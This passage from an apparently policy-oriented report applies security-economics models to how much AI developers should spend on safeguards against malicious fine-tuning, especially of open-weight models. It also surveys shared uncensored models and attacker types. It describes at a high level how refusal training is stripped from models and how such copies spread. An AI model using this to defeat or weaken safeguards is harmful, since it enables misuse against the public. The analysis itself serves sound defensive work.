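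British banks went through such a cycle. When they replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud rose sharply at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card. Many banks then issued devices that check PINs for online payments.

Böhme and Moore compared a defender who can invest only once, at the start, with one who can add defences after each attack. An attack costs the defender $25,000, and the attacker's estimated costs start at $15,000 and rise in steps of $1,000.

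| Uncertainty about attack costs | Invests once: defences bought | Invests once: rounds with an attack | Can respond: defences bought at the start | Can respond: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, eleven defences close every route that costs the attacker $25,000 or less, and waiting has no advantage. At an uncertainty of 1, the defender that can respond buys fewer defences at the start and suffers more attacks. But its return on security spending is 52.8%, compared with 31.2% for the defender that has only one chance, because it wastes less money defending routes that nobody would have used. At an uncertainty of 4 or above, the defender with only one chance buys nothing, since it can't tell which defences would help.

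This argument for waiting doesn't apply to weights that are already public. An attack may reveal the weakest route, but the developer can't close it in downloaded copies, so the developer is like the defender who invests only once. A developer that is very uncertain about attack costs may find that no safeguard is worth buying, even though several would have been worthwhile if it could have added others later.

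The developer can improve its position by reducing its uncertainty about its weaknesses before release. In Böhme and Moore's example, a defender who invests once is attacked in every round when the uncertainty is 4, but in 2.4% of rounds when it is 1. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends their model by adding spending on secure development before release, which reduces this uncertainty and raises the attacker's cost. This supports an AI developer paying for a broad search for cheap attacks before deciding which safeguards to strengthen.

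A hosted service can respond to attacks, but the figures still overstate the benefit of waiting. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's losses and acknowledge that a policy that is rational for a firm may harm the public. Most of the harm from malicious fine-tuning falls on people other than the developer. The model also assumes that the defender can survive an attack and learn from it, which is reasonable for card fraud but not when a single successful attack would be a disaster.

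## How much to spend against one rational attacker

A developer has to decide how large its safeguard budget should be, as well as how to divide it. The standard starting point is *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which models a firm protecting its data from an attacker who behaves the same way whatever the firm spends. Later models let the attacker respond to the firm's spending, and the best budget may then be several times larger, or zero.

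### A threat that never changes

Let *S*(*z*) be the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent *z* on extra security. Let *L* be the firm's loss from a breach, multiplied by the fixed probability that someone attacks. The expected loss without extra security is *S*(0) × *L*, and the net benefit of spending *z* is

[*S*(0) − *S*(*z*)] × *L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

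Gordon and Loeb worked this out for two families of functions, in which *α* and *β* measure how effective the spending is:

*S*(*z*) = *S*(0) / (1 + *αz*)^*β* and *S*(*z*) = *S*(0)^(1 + *αz*).

For both families, the best budget is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra security. It is often much lower. Suppose *L* is $400,000, an attack is certain to succeed unless the firm acts, and the first formula applies with *α* = 0.00001 and *β* = 1. Spending $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, but another $100,000 only reduces it to a third. The best budget is $100,000, which is 25% of the expected loss.

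Under the second formula, some assets are too exposed to be worth protecting. With the same *α* and *L*, the firm should spend nothing if *S*(0) is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. At 0.9, for example, spending $100,000 lowers the probability to 0.81, which reduces the expected loss by only $36,000. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company that wants to sell one of its businesses. So many people could leak the news that guarding it may cost more than it saves. An open-weight model protected only by refusal training is similarly exposed because there are many cheap ways to undo the protection.

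### Exceptions to the 37% rule

The rule depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. It holds whenever each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) credits this generalisation to the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov.

Some threats don't fit that pattern because a firm can eliminate them at a finite cost. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* uses such threats to construct counterexamples in which the best budget approaches 50% of the expected loss. Without a technical condition on the smoothness of the function, it could approach 100%. For example, if the expected loss is $100,000 and every dollar of security prevents $1.05 of it until no risk is left, the firm should spend about $95,000.

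Gordon and Loeb also assume that even the first dollar of spending has some effect. Tamper-resistant training may have no effect until it raises the cost of an attack above what the attacker can or will pay. If reaching that point costs $1.9 million and prevents an expected loss of $2 million, the training is worth buying, although it costs 95% of that loss.

Their model covers only the firm's own losses and excludes catastrophic ones. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension that includes harm to outsiders. In the $400,000 example, if a breach would also cost other people $1.2 million, the best budget triples to $300,000. Most of the harm from malicious fine-tuning falls on outsiders, so a developer's budget can depend more on whether it counts that harm than on the exact percentage in the rule.

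### An attacker who can try again

*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) keeps Gordon and Loeb's functions but lets the attacker respond. It adapts a model of weapons deployment developed at the RAND Corporation around 1951. The defender moves first, as in the basic game, and the attacker then decides how many attempts to make.

Each attempt costs him *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others. A success is worth *G*. He chooses the number of attempts, *y*, that maximises

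*G* × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*y*] − *c* × *y*.

The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. The attacker does not try if *q* is at most 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*), which is close to *c*/*G* when an attempt costs little compared with the prize. At that threshold, one success costs about as much, on average, as it is worth. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that brings *q* down to this level the price of deterrence.

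In one of their examples, a success is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1. If the defender spends *z*, *q* falls from 0.75 to 0.75/(1 + *z*). Their formulas give the following results (*y* measures effort, so it need not be a whole number).

| Defender's spending | Chance that one attempt works | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's total cost |
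|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.7 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 2.2 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | 8.5 |
| 5.0 | 12.5% | 2.2 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 6.9 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

A defender that used Gordon and Loeb's formula and expected a single attempt would spend 1.7 and expect a total cost of 4.5. But the attacker would respond by making almost twice as many attempts, which would raise the total cost to 8.6. The defender does best to spend 6.9, the full amount needed to deter the attacker. This is about 74% of what it would expect to lose if it spent nothing.

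Full deterrence isn't always the best choice. Ebel and Mitra prove that the defender's best decision is always to pay the price of deterrence, to spend some smaller amount or to spend nothing, and that a slight change in the starting vulnerability can move it from one to another. In a second example, a success is worth $100,000 to the attacker and costs the defender the same, each attempt costs $10,000, and the second of Gordon and Loeb's formulas applies with *α* = 0.0001. If an attempt initially has a 79% chance of working, deterrence costs about $90,000 and doing nothing leads to an expected loss of about $94,000, so the defender should pay. At 80%, deterrence costs about $95,000 and the defender should spend nothing. (Gordon and Loeb's formula would recommend about $26,000 at 79%.)

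Partial spending works poorly in this example because the attacker compensates by making more attempts. When the starting chance is 79%, the first $45,000 reduces the probability of a breach from 94% to 69%, and the next $45,000 reduces it to zero.

Near the switching point, the defender's costs are almost the same whether it deters the attacker or does nothing. Doing nothing, however, exposes the public to a 94% chance of a breach that deterrence would prevent. A developer that counted only its own losses could therefore leave the public at risk to save itself very little.

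As in an attack on published weights, the defender in the model invests once and the attacker can then try as often as he likes. If a retraining run costs $100 and a successful one is worth $5,000 to him, the safeguard deters him only if no more than about 2% of runs succeed. The match is imperfect because repeated runs on the same weights aren't independent, so a method that fails once may fail every time.

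### A race to find the flaw

Majumdar and Chavan study a defender that can keep looking for weaknesses and repairing them. Their model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | The attacker's search effort |
| *c_A* | His cost per unit of effort |
| *r* | The rate at which one unit of effort finds a usable flaw |
| *m* | The rate at which the defender finds and fixes the flaw first |
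| *μ* | The rate at which the defender repairs the system after a successful attack |
| *v* | The attacker's gain per month while the attack continues to work |
| *L* | The defender's loss per month over the same period |

A rate of two per month means an average wait of half a month. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The defender chooses *m* and *μ*.
2. The attacker observes them, chooses *a* and pays *c_A* × *a* in advance.
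3. Both sides search for the flaw. If the defender finds it first, the attacker gets nothing.
4. If the attacker finds it first, he profits until the defender repairs the system, which takes 1/*μ* months on average.

The attacker searches at the rate *ra* and the defender at the rate *m*, so the attacker wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). His expected payoff is

(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *c_A* × *a*.

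To find the deterrence threshold, consider an attacker who is not searching at all. A small amount of effort raises his chance of winning by about *r*/*m* per unit, and winning is worth *v*/*μ*. Searching is therefore not worthwhile if *vr*/(*mμ*) is no more than *c_A*, or equivalently if

*m* × *μ* ≥ *θ*, where *θ* = *vr*/*c_A*.

Each further unit of effort adds less than the one before, so if the first isn't worth its cost, later units aren't either. The defender can reach the threshold by finding flaws faster, repairing attacked systems faster, or both.

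For a given repair rate, a discovery rate of *M* = *θ*/*μ* deters the attacker. If the discovery rate *m* is lower, he searches at the rate √(*Mm*) − *m* and succeeds with probability 1 − √(*m*/*M*).

### When partial protection is best

Suppose *M* is 25, the defender already has a discovery rate of 1, and a successful attack costs it 100 on average before the repair. (This last figure, *A*, is *L*/*μ*.) If each extra unit of discovery costs *κ*, the defender's total cost is

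*κ* × (*m* − 1) + 100 × [1 − √(*m*/25)].

Calculus shows that a little more discovery reduces the expected loss at a rate of 10/√*m* per unit. This is 10 at the baseline and falls to 2 as *m* approaches 25. The best policy therefore depends on the price:

- If a unit costs 10 or more, the defender should spend nothing extra.
- If it costs between 2 and 10, the defender should buy some protection but stop before the attacker gives up.
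- If it costs 2 or less, the defender should buy exactly enough to deter him.

At a price of 4, the defender stops when 10/√*m* = 4, which gives *m* = 6.25.

| Discovery rate, *m* | Attacker's search rate | Chance of compromise | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 6.25 | 6.25 | 50% | 21 | 50 | 71 |
| 16 | 4 | 20% | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 96 | 0 | 96 |

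Full deterrence costs this defender more than doing nothing, even though it prevents every attack. This result depends heavily on whose losses count. If counting harm to outsiders raised the loss per successful attack from 100 to 200, full deterrence would still cost 4 but would become the best choice.

Partial protection is attractive here because the first units of discovery have the most effect. In Ebel and Mitra's $100,000 example they have the least, so the defender should either deter the attacker completely or not try. A developer therefore needs to know how its attackers would respond to early spending before it chooses partial protection.

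Neither model has been fitted to real attacks, and Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative. They checked their solution against numerical optimisation in 300 random settings and simulated the race at several of the solutions, which confirms the algebra but does not test the assumptions.

### More attacks and fewer successes

As the defender in the table raises *m* from 1 to 6.25, the attacker searches more than 50% harder, yet his chance of success falls from 80% to 50%. When the defender is slow, the attacker will probably win anyway, so extra effort gains him little. A faster defender makes the race closer, so an extra unit of search is more likely to decide it. The attacker's effort peaks when *m* is a quarter of *M*, where he has an even chance of winning. Beyond that point, his chances are poor enough that he searches less.

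The attacker's chance of success keeps falling as the defender's effort rises, because his own effort never grows by as large a percentage. At *m* = 1 he searches four times as fast as the defender, at *m* = 6.25 equally fast, and at *m* = 16 a quarter as fast.

Ebel and Mitra's attacker follows the same pattern. In their first example, his attempts rise from 1.9 to 3.7 before falling to zero, while the chance of a breach falls steadily. An earlier version of their work, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), states that lowering the success rate of a single attempt always lowers the chance of a breach, until the attacker gives up.

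In other models of conflict, the sides also put in the most effort when they are closely matched. In *Strategic Cyberwarfare* (Lillethun and Sharma, 2024), two countries spend more on cyber conflict when the effective values they place on winning are similar. Similarly, in *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment* (Hausken, 2006), a defending firm's security spending peaks at an intermediate level of attack.

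A developer that tightens the checks on its hosted service may therefore see more attempts at misuse, and this increase alone doesn't show that the new checks have failed. The developer should look at how many attempts succeed and how long the successful ones last.

### Paying for faster repair

So far the repair rate has been fixed, but Majumdar and Chavan also let the defender pay to increase it. Let *η* be the cost of one unit of repair rate. If the defender needs more of both discovery and repair than it already has, the cheapest way to deter the attacker is to set *m* = √(*ηθ*/*κ*) and *μ* = *θ*/*m*. The cheaper repair is relative to discovery, the more the defender should rely on repair.

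In one experiment, discovery costs 0.6 per unit, repair costs 1.2, and both rates start at 1. When *θ* is about 6.7, deterring the attacker through discovery alone costs 3.40. Using both discovery and repair reduces the cost to 2.58.

Repair matters most when attacks cost little. At the lowest attack cost in the same experiment, the defender does best by spending nothing on extra discovery and raising the repair rate to 2.4. The attack still happens, but the attacker has less time to profit from it. Compared with spending on discovery alone, this cuts the expected duration of compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10.

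A developer that hosts fine-tuning can make this kind of repair, since it can withdraw a harmful model or close an account as soon as it discovers the misuse. The fine-tuning attacks measured so far are often very cheap, so being able to act quickly may be worth more to such a developer than a better initial check.

### When no one can repair the model

Majumdar and Chavan's paper is about systems that the defender can patch. Applying it to open weights is an interpretation, but doing so shows what a developer loses by giving up the ability to patch.

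In this example, the defender again pays 4 for each unit of discovery, and a successful attack costs it 100 a month until it repairs the system. The table shows what happens as repair becomes slower.

| Average time to repair | Discovery rate needed for deterrence | Cost of deterrence | Best discovery rate | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25 | 96 | 6.25 | 71 |
| 10 months | 250 | 996 | 62.5 | 746 |
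| 100 months | 2,500 | 9,996 | 625 | 7,496 |

In every row, the best policy leaves a 50% chance of compromise. As *μ* approaches zero, the discovery rate needed for deterrence, *θ*/*μ*, grows without limit. Slower repair doesn't change the price at which full deterrence is worth buying, which is still 2 or less, because it raises the defender's potential loss in the same proportion as the discovery rate needed. But as repair slows, a developer with a finite budget will eventually be unable to pay for that rate.

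Publishing the weights also changes the race itself. Since the developer can't fix downloaded copies, all useful discovery has to happen before release.

Majumdar and Chavan's results on testing indicate how much work this could take. Suppose a model has 1,000 flaws and each round of testing has at least a 5% chance of finding any given remaining flaw. If every repair works and lasts, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of fixing them all. Repairs that generalise greatly reduce the work. Suppose instead that each round tests one of 1,000 possible attacks at random. If each repair blocks only the attack tested, blocking them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 20 equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the average falls to about 72 rounds.

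These figures assume a fixed list of attacks. If the list keeps growing, the defender may eventually block each attack but always have at least one left to block. A developer has to stop adding defenses when it publishes the weights, so in that case it would release a model with at least one unblocked attack.

After release, the developer has to rely on safeguards that lower *θ* by making the search more expensive, less productive or less rewarding. But *θ* may rise again as attackers get better tools. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argued that advanced AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. If new tools doubled the productivity of a search and halved its cost, *θ* would quadruple.

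Without discovery or repair after release, Majumdar and Chavan's model implies that no safeguard can deter the attacker if *θ* is above zero, because he eventually finds a flaw with even the slightest effort and then profits from it forever. This is too pessimistic, since a real attacker won't wait indefinitely and may have to spend a substantial minimum amount before he has any chance of success.

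### Can obsolescence replace repair?

A published model may become less useful to attackers as it ages, for example because software companies fix the flaws it can exploit or because its advice goes out of date. This could limit the attacker's profits, as repair does in Majumdar and Chavan's model.

Suppose that, in each month, there is a constant chance that the model loses its value, and that this happens at the rate *ω*. Obsolescence can end the attacker's opportunity before he finds a flaw, as the defender's discovery does, or cut short his profits afterwards, as repair does. Replacing both *m* and *μ* with *ω* changes the condition for deterrence to

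*ω*² ≥ *θ*.

If an attacker would gain $5,000 a month, and $200 of effort finds flaws at a rate of one a month, *θ* is 25. Obsolescence would deter the attacker only if the model became obsolete at a rate of five a month, which means an average lifetime of about six days. Few models are likely to become useless to attackers that quickly. A safeguard that raised the cost of the search a hundredfold, to $20,000, would lower *θ* to 0.25, and obsolescence would then deter the attacker if the model's average lifetime were two months or less.

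Obsolescence also protects the public less than repair does. Repair ends both the attacker's gain and the harm he causes, but an attacker whose model is out of date may switch to a newer one. Some knowledge stays dangerous even after better models appear. A model that helps people break into computers loses some of its value as software improves, but correct instructions for making a poison still work.

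The developer also has little control over how quickly its model becomes obsolete, so it can't simply spend more to speed up obsolescence when *θ* rises. A developer could include the model's expected lifetime in its estimate of the attacker's gain, but it shouldn't assume that its responsibility for the harm ends when the model goes out of date.

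## Many attackers with unequal budgets

Against a single attacker who counts his costs exactly, a safeguard may achieve nothing until the attack cost passes a threshold, and then stop him completely. A developer that publishes a popular model faces many attackers, from teenagers with gaming computers to intelligence agencies. Raising the attack cost stops only some of them, so the benefit depends on how their budgets are distributed.

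### The share still able to attack

An attacker won't pay more than the capability is worth to him, so "budget" here means the smaller of *B* and *V*. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of attackers with a budget below *x*. If an attack costs *c(s)*, the share who can carry it out is 1 − *F*(*c(s)*).

Suppose budgets follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. The median budget is $1,000 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 2, so about two-thirds of attackers have between $135 and $7,400. These figures are invented, since nobody has surveyed malicious fine-tuners. The last two columns of the table assume 1,000 attackers.

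| Attack cost | Share still able to attack | Attackers stopped by adding $100 | Attackers stopped by adding 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 79% | 63 | 14 |
| $2,000 | 36% | 9 | 18 |
| $20,000 | 6.7% | 0.3 | 6 |
| $200,000 | 0.4% | 0.003 | 0.5 |

Adding $100 to the cost of an attack stops the most attackers when the attack is cheap. But many safeguards, such as tamper-resistant training, multiply the cost instead of adding a fixed sum. A given percentage increase stops the most attackers when the cost is near the attackers' median budget.

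### Where extra protection counts

A slightly stronger safeguard stops only the attackers whose budgets lie between the old attack cost and the new one. Let *N* be the number of attackers, *f* the density of budgets (the slope of *F*), and *c′(s)* the rise in attack cost per unit of safeguard. If each attacker would do harm *H*, the marginal prevented misuse is

*N* × *f*(*c(s)*) × *c′(s)* × *H*.

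The four factors multiply, so a safeguard can raise the attack cost a lot and still prevent very little. If the attackers were 900 hobbyists with less than $100 each and 100 criminals with between $30,000 and $100,000 each, raising the attack cost from $200 to $20,000 would stop nobody, because the hobbyists already couldn't afford the attack and the criminals still could. Raising it again, to $110,000, would stop every criminal.

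### When richer attackers do more harm

The model so far assumes that every attacker does the same harm. If attackers with larger budgets do more, stopping the most attackers is no longer the same as preventing the most harm.

In the lognormal example, let *z* be ln(*c*/1,000)/2, which is how many standard deviations the attack cost is above the median. If harm is proportional to *B* raised to the power *k*, the share of the total potential harm that remains is Φ(2*k* − *z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares three cases. In the middle one, an attacker with a hundred times as much money does ten times as much harm.

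| Rise in attack cost | Harm prevented if all do equal harm | If harm grows with the square root of the budget | If harm is proportional to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to $2,000 | 43% | 22% | 5% |
| $2,000 to $20,000 | 30% | 43% | 26% |
| $20,000 to $200,000 | 6% | 26% | 43% |

The best step to pay for can be the first, second or third, depending only on how harm grows with an attacker's budget. A modest safeguard may work well for a developer worried about petty fraud, but it is nearly worthless for one worried mainly about a few well-funded groups.

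### One attacker can supply the rest

The calculation also assumes that every attacker retrains the model separately. Once one attacker publishes a retrained copy, the others only have to find it and run it.

The chance that at least one of *N* independent attackers can afford the attack is 1 − *F*(*c*)^*N*. With 100 attackers and the same lognormal budgets, this chance is above 99.9% when the attack costs $20,000 and about one-third when it costs $200,000. To keep it below 5%, the developer would have to raise the cost to about $710,000, or to $2.4 million if there were 1,000 attackers. A more popular model, which would draw more attackers, therefore needs a higher attack cost for the same protection.

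Not everyone who can alter a model will publish the altered version, so the next table assumes that one capable attacker in ten does. It also assumes that finding and running the published version costs $50.

| Attack cost | Able to attack alone, out of 100 | Chance that someone publishes | Expected number able, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 79 | Above 99.9% | 93 |
| $2,000 | 36 | 98% | 92 |
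| $20,000 | 7 | 49% | 49 |
| $200,000 | 0.4 | 4% | 4 |

When attackers share, raising the cost of an attack from $200 to $2,000 stops only one or two of them, compared with 43 without sharing. Raising it from $20,000 to $200,000 stops about 45 instead of 6, because it usually prevents the first copy from appearing.

### Altered models in circulation

People already routinely share models that have been modified only to stop refusing requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. At least 1,055 accounts produced them, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Other users made 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and can run on ordinary computers.

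Before late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how models work internally. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command, which raised output from about 89 original models a month to about 338.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards on Hugging Face and found that a third of them had spread to five other platforms. About 75% of the 11,598 were compressed versions of other models. In a small sample, the compressed copies answered 68% of harmful requests, only slightly fewer than the 72% answered by the models they came from. The average model had 15,461 downloads, but this overstates the demand for altered models because the count includes popular models that never had safeguards.

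Neither study shows how much harm these models cause. 10a Labs also found 1,643 GitHub applications built on these models and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve malicious or legitimate purposes, and some were security tools that defenders might use. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the applications and did not measure its accuracy.

The harm is clearer for models that generate images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which says offenders prefer open models because they can use them offline, with little chance of moderation or detection.

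### What limits sharing

An attacker may keep his model secret to preserve an advantage over rivals or because publishing it could expose him. A state agency has both reasons. A criminal who wants to make money may sell access instead of giving the weights away. Lin and colleagues describe a service with a reported 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. At that price, keeping the weights secret barely limits who can use the model.

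Takedowns have had little lasting effect. One account responsible for 936 of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies remained available elsewhere. Three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies, so acting against the largest distributors would affect more of the supply than acting against the people who alter the models. It still wouldn't reach copies on file-sharing networks. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that the French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a network that no single party controls.

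Even so, making copies harder to find and use may help. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications began to rise sharply in mid-2025, after a popular program had made altered models easy to install and months before the supply of such models jumped. In the lognormal example, raising the cost of finding and running a shared copy from $50 to $500 would reduce the number of people able to use it from 93 in 100 to 64 in 100.

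Specialised data are probably the strongest limit. If the developer filtered out the knowledge an attacker wants, the attacker needs a copy that somebody has trained on the missing material, and most public models involve much cheaper changes. Among the 562 models whose makers disclosed the training method, Lin and colleagues found only 39 in which training had adjusted every weight. Makers described more than 5,000 of the 11,598 models as offering general uncensored content, and 413 as offering help with hacking. None of the ten functions the researchers list concerns biological or chemical weapons, but the list is based on makers' descriptions, and someone with such a model might not advertise it.

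Attackers can also share methods. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found experienced users giving newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own malicious services. These make the necessary skills easier to acquire, even if nobody publishes a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that techniques are harder to contain than weights because people can pass them on in conversation. It discusses AI companies' trade secrets, but the same is true of a cheap way to defeat a safeguard.

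### Several types of attacker

A Bayesian Stackelberg game replaces the smooth distribution with a few types of attacker. The developer knows how common each type is but not which type it will meet. It commits to one safeguard, and each type responds in its own best way. If type *i* has probability *pᵢ* and its response is *aᵢ*(*s*), the developer chooses *s* to minimise

*k*(*s*) + *N* × Σ *pᵢ* × *Harm*(*s*, *aᵢ*(*s*)).

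Consider 100 attackers of three types:

- 80 hobbyists, who have $500 and would each do $1,000 of harm;
- 19 fraudsters, who have $15,000 and would each do $100,000 of harm;
- one organised group, which has $1 million and would do $5 million of harm.

The attack initially costs $200. The developer need only consider raising that cost to one of three levels, each just above one attacker type's budget, because any level in between would cost the developer more without stopping any more attackers. The amounts the developer would have to spend are again invented.

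| Attack cost | Developer's spending | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 | $6.98 million | $6.98 million |
| Just above $500 | $0.05 million | $6.90 million | $6.95 million |
| Just above $15,000 | $0.50 million | $5.00 million | $5.50 million |
| Just above $1 million | $10.00 million | 0 | $10.00 million |

There are now several thresholds instead of one, and the developer does best to choose an intermediate safeguard that deters the hobbyists and fraudsters but not the organised group. This result would no longer hold if any type that could afford the attack published its model, because everyone else could then attack too. Only the $10 million safeguard would then prevent any harm, and it costs more than the harm it prevents, so the developer would do best to spend nothing.

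Open weights give everyone the same safeguard, but a hosted service can do better by treating types differently, for example by asking for more proof of identity from customers who want to train on sensitive subjects.

Sometimes a developer can't assign probabilities to the attacker types. Sinha and colleagues describe models in which the defender knows only a range for each unknown quantity and prepares for the worst case. This approach is unhelpful if the range is wide. If the budget could be anything from $1,000 to $1 million, the defender plans for an attacker with $1 million and treats every safeguard that attacker can afford to defeat as useless, even if it would stop many poorer attackers.

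### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers misjudge costs, overrate their skills and act on impulse. A quantal response model allows for this by making an attacker more likely to choose an option the better it is for him, without making the best option certain. In security games, Sinha and colleagues give a common form in which the probability of attacking target *t* is proportional to

*e*^(*wₜxₜ* + *aₜ*),

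where *xₜ* is the chance that the target has a guard, *aₜ* is its attractiveness, and *wₜ* is a negative number that measures how strongly guards put attackers off.

When the only choice is whether to retrain a model, the same idea gives

probability of attack = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*λ*(*V* − *c*))).

*λ* measures how precisely the attacker weighs his options. When *λ* is zero, he picks each option with equal probability, and as *λ* grows, he approaches the perfectly rational attacker of the basic game. In the table, the capability is worth $5,000 to him, he can afford any of the costs shown, and *λ* is 0.001 per dollar.

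| Attack cost | Perfectly rational attacker | Attacker who makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Attacks | Attacks 98% of the time |
| $4,000 | Attacks | 73% |
| $5,000 | Stays away | 50% |
| $6,000 | Stays away | 27% |
| $9,000 | Stays away | 2% |

Harm now falls gradually as spending rises, instead of dropping sharply at a threshold. Some spending below the old threshold now prevents harm, and spending somewhat above it is still worthwhile. That extra spending matters more if the attacker reconsiders every month. If he has a 27% chance of attacking each month, independent of his earlier decisions, he has a 98% chance of attacking at least once within a year. At a cost of $9,000, the chance of an attack within a year is about 20%.

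Mistakes don't help an attacker with too little money. Someone with $1,000 may mistakenly start a $6,000 attack, but he will run out of money before he succeeds. Quantal response therefore blurs the threshold set by *V* but not the one set by the money he can raise.

Fitting such a model requires records of past behaviour. Sinha and colleagues cite patrol planning against poachers, who are less calculating than the attackers in standard security games. Developers of open-weight models have no comparable records because they cannot observe people retraining a downloaded model, so they would have to guess *λ*.

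### What is known about real attackers

The best-known classification of attackers in AI security comes from RAND, an American research organisation, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five tiers, based on the ability to steal a model from a company:

1. amateurs, including hobbyist hackers;
2. professional hackers working alone, and capable groups making a moderate effort;
3. criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees;
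4. leading state institutions in their ordinary operations;
5. the same institutions in their top-priority operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion.

In the lognormal example, only about one attacker in 400 billion would have $1 billion. Some states have that much money, so a curve that describes ordinary criminals reasonably well can badly underestimate the richest attackers. A developer concerned about states should add them as a separate type.

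Attackers can differ in their costs (*c*) as well as their budgets (*B*). In an example from RAND, developing a way to break into a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has the staff and infrastructure pays much less for each additional attack. Similarly, an agency with its own computers, specialists and data could retrain a model for less than an outsider. If so, the same safeguard is weaker against the richest attackers. Evidence about these attackers is also the hardest to get, because most state operations known to RAND's experts never became public.

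Reports of misuse suggest that the gap between the tiers is narrowing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by state services, criminals and lone individuals, and concludes that AI has removed much of the difference in labour and tools between them. Some extortionists didn't pay for their AI, but stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical attackers are like.

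In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They scored each account on how dangerous its activity was and how much AI had helped. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation.

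This is only weak evidence against the idea that harm rises in proportion to an attacker's resources, because skill isn't the same as money and the score doesn't measure actual damage. The accounts also belonged to people who used a closed model and got caught, so the data would not include someone who retrains an open model at home.

### Why many feasible attacks never happen

Counting everyone who could afford an attack overestimates the number who will carry it out. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley ask why most internet users come to no harm each year despite poor security. They argue that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

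*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) divides a criminal's costs into choosing a victim, gaining access and turning the access into money. The last is often the hardest. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to convert the transfers into payments that can't be reversed, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010, but its owners apparently earned just $2.7 million.

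Choosing victims is hard when each attack takes effort. If a fraction *d* of the population is profitable to attack and a fraction *T* of the attacks must succeed to cover costs, the attacker needs a clue that is *T*/*d* times as common among profitable victims as among others. With one person in 10,000 profitable and one attack in 20 needing to succeed, the clue must be 500 times as common. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that such an attacker needs wealth to be visible and concentrated among a few people.

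For malicious fine-tuning, *V* may therefore be much lower than the amount a criminal hopes to steal. A fine-tuned model may write his messages or software, but he still has to find victims and collect the money. Many people who could afford to fine-tune a model would gain nothing from it.

This limit may be weakening. Herley's examples of attacks that don't scale include tailored phishing and long confidence tricks, which language models can now carry out cheaply. If AI cut the cost per victim to a tenth, the attacker in the example would need only one success in 200, and a clue 50 times as common would be enough.

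Herley restricts the argument to crime for profit, so it also doesn't apply to people who want the harm itself. A terrorist doesn't have to turn access into money, so the difficulty of doing so won't deter him, and a developer should assume that he will attack if he can afford to.

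## Substitute models and other developers' safeguards

An attacker who finds one model too expensive to retrain may turn to another. The attacker's potential gain from the other model limits how much a developer can achieve by hardening its own model, and that limit changes whenever another developer changes its safeguards.

### The cap on useful hardening

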